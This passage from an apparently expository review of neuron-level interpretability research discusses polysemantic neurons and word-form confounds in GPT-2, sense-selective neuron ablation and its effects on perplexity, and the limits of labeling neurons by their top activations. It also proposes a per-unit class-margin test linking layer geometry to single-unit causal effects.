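Ait Hou and Hwa then used standard scores to flag neurons with several meanings. About 57% of the input pairs that activated the flagged neurons involved a shared word form rather than a distinct concept. This figure describes input pairs, not the share of neurons misclassified. It covers only ambiguous words chosen for the test, and the researchers warn against reading it as a general rate. When they corrected the scores for neurons that detect word forms, between 6.5% and 10.4% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2 were no longer flagged. They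 consider this a lower bound because the correction covered only the 50 strongest form detectors for each word.

Word identity can confound measurements of class selectivity because the result depends on how the classes are labeled. A neuron that responds to every use of "bank" is highly selective when the classes are input words, but looks unselective when the classes are finance and geography.

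### Removing neurons for one sense

Ait Hou and Hwa also tested whether neurons that distinguish word senses affect the model's predictions. For two senses A and B, a neuron's sense selectivity is

|μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>| / σ,

where μ<sub>A</sub> and μ<sub>B</sub> are its average activations for the two senses and σ is the pooled standard deviation within them. Unlike the class selectivity index, this doesn't change when every activation rises by a constant. They call a neuron sense-selective above 2 and sense-blind below 0.5, provided that a sense-blind neuron is also reasonably active. Fewer than 1% of neurons were sense-selective.

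For 53 words, one experiment on GPT-2 replaced the activations of 142 neurons with their averages and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse.

| Neurons replaced | Change for sense A | Change for sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The result for sense B is convincing, since replacing its neurons hurt the model's performance on that sense far more than any other replacement did. The result for sense A is much weaker. Replacing random neurons changed perplexity for that sense by 0.64, slightly more than replacing its own neurons did, although in the opposite direction.

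The effect of replacing sense-selective neurons, relative to other neurons, was also smaller in larger models. In models with up to 345 million parameters, replacing them changed the output distribution three to five times as much as replacing the same number of other neurons. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, it changed the distribution only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much. All of these changes were small in absolute terms, as expected when replacing about 50 neurons out of thousands.

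The same distinction slightly improved ROME, a method that edits facts in a model by altering the weights of a feed-forward network. When Ait Hou and Hwa restricted the edits to sense-selective neurons, a score for preserving the word's other sense rose from 0.519 to 0.540. The gain is probably real (p = 0.002).

In other recent experiments on language models, Yang and colleagues switched off attention heads, and Solinsky and Pakhomov removed directions found by sparse autoencoders. Their results show that parts of a model can have specific effects, but not that individual neurons do, because neither group intervened on single neurons.

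### From a layer's geometry to one unit

None of these experiments shows that geometry can predict which units in a layer are selective. Separation and selectivity both tend to rise with depth in image classifiers, but Leavitt and Morcos nearly eliminated selectivity with little loss of accuracy. Splitting a squared distance into one term per unit isn't a prediction either, because each term is computed from that unit's own activations.

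Researchers have had more success predicting which units matter causally, though not from geometry. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which class would be harmed most by removing a channel, given the channel's selectivity for every class. On two new copies of AlexNet, it was right for 38% of channels, far better than chance with 365 classes. The sum of a channel's absolute weights was a useful predictor of both the overall damage and the damage to the worst-hit class.

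A unit's class selectivity doesn't determine its response to a given sample, because averages hide how activations vary within a class. One channel might have an activation of 6 for every goldfinch, while another has 30 for a fifth of goldfinches and 0 for the rest. Both have a class average of 6. If they also respond equally to other classes, they have the same selectivity, even though the second channel doesn't respond to most goldfinches.

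Some neurons sort single samples well. Dravid and colleagues took a Rosetta neuron in Pythia 6.9B that responded to JavaScript and used its activation to rank functions written in several programming languages. They then selected the highest-ranked functions, up to the total amount of text in the JavaScript functions. This selection matched the JavaScript functions with an F1 score of 0.98. A second neuron, which also responded to JavaScript but had no match in the other model, scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for a random selection. The comparison involves only two neurons, but it shows that a neuron can respond to JavaScript without reliably distinguishing it from other languages. It doesn't show that Pythia uses the first neuron to recognise JavaScript.

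The second neuron's failure shows that labeling a neuron by its strongest responses can mislead. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025), for example, sorts the neurons of LLaVA 1.5, which processes images and text, by their responses to 50 of 23,000 samples, so the labels may not hold for the other 99.8%.

Verbal descriptions of typical neurons predict their activations only moderately well. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to describe neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, and to separate each neuron's meanings. It found an average of two to six meanings per neuron, depending on the model and layer. The correlation between predicted and actual activations on new text averaged 0.39 to 0.66. Correlations of that size account for roughly 15% to 44% of the variation.

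Ait Hou and Hwa came closest to measuring geometry and unit behaviour together. They measured the similarity of whole activation vectors and the selectivity of single neurons in the same layers and on the same collection of sentences, and tested the effect of replacing neurons. But they used the similarities to expose the confound, not to predict what any neuron would do. Ponde and colleagues measured both class distances and differences in single coordinates on the same sentences, but only at the last layer and without altering any units.

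A direct test could start from the class-mean margin. If squared distances replace plain ones, the margin of sample x between its own class A and another class B splits into one term per unit:

2(μ<sub>A,i</sub> − μ<sub>B,i</sub>) · (x<sub>i</sub> − (μ<sub>A,i</sub> + μ<sub>B,i</sub>)/2).

Suppose unit i's average activation is 6 for goldfinch pictures and 2 for pictures of class B. The unit's term is +24 for a goldfinch picture that activates it at 7 and −24 for one that activates it at 1, so the same selective unit moves one goldfinch picture towards its class and another away from it.

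An experimenter could compute these terms for new pictures at every layer, then set one unit at a time to its average activation and record which pictures the network classifies differently. If the terms predicted these changes better than the selectivity index did, sample-level geometry in the network's own axes would be a useful guide to single units. Repeating the test in a randomly rotated layer would show how much of that success depended on the axes.
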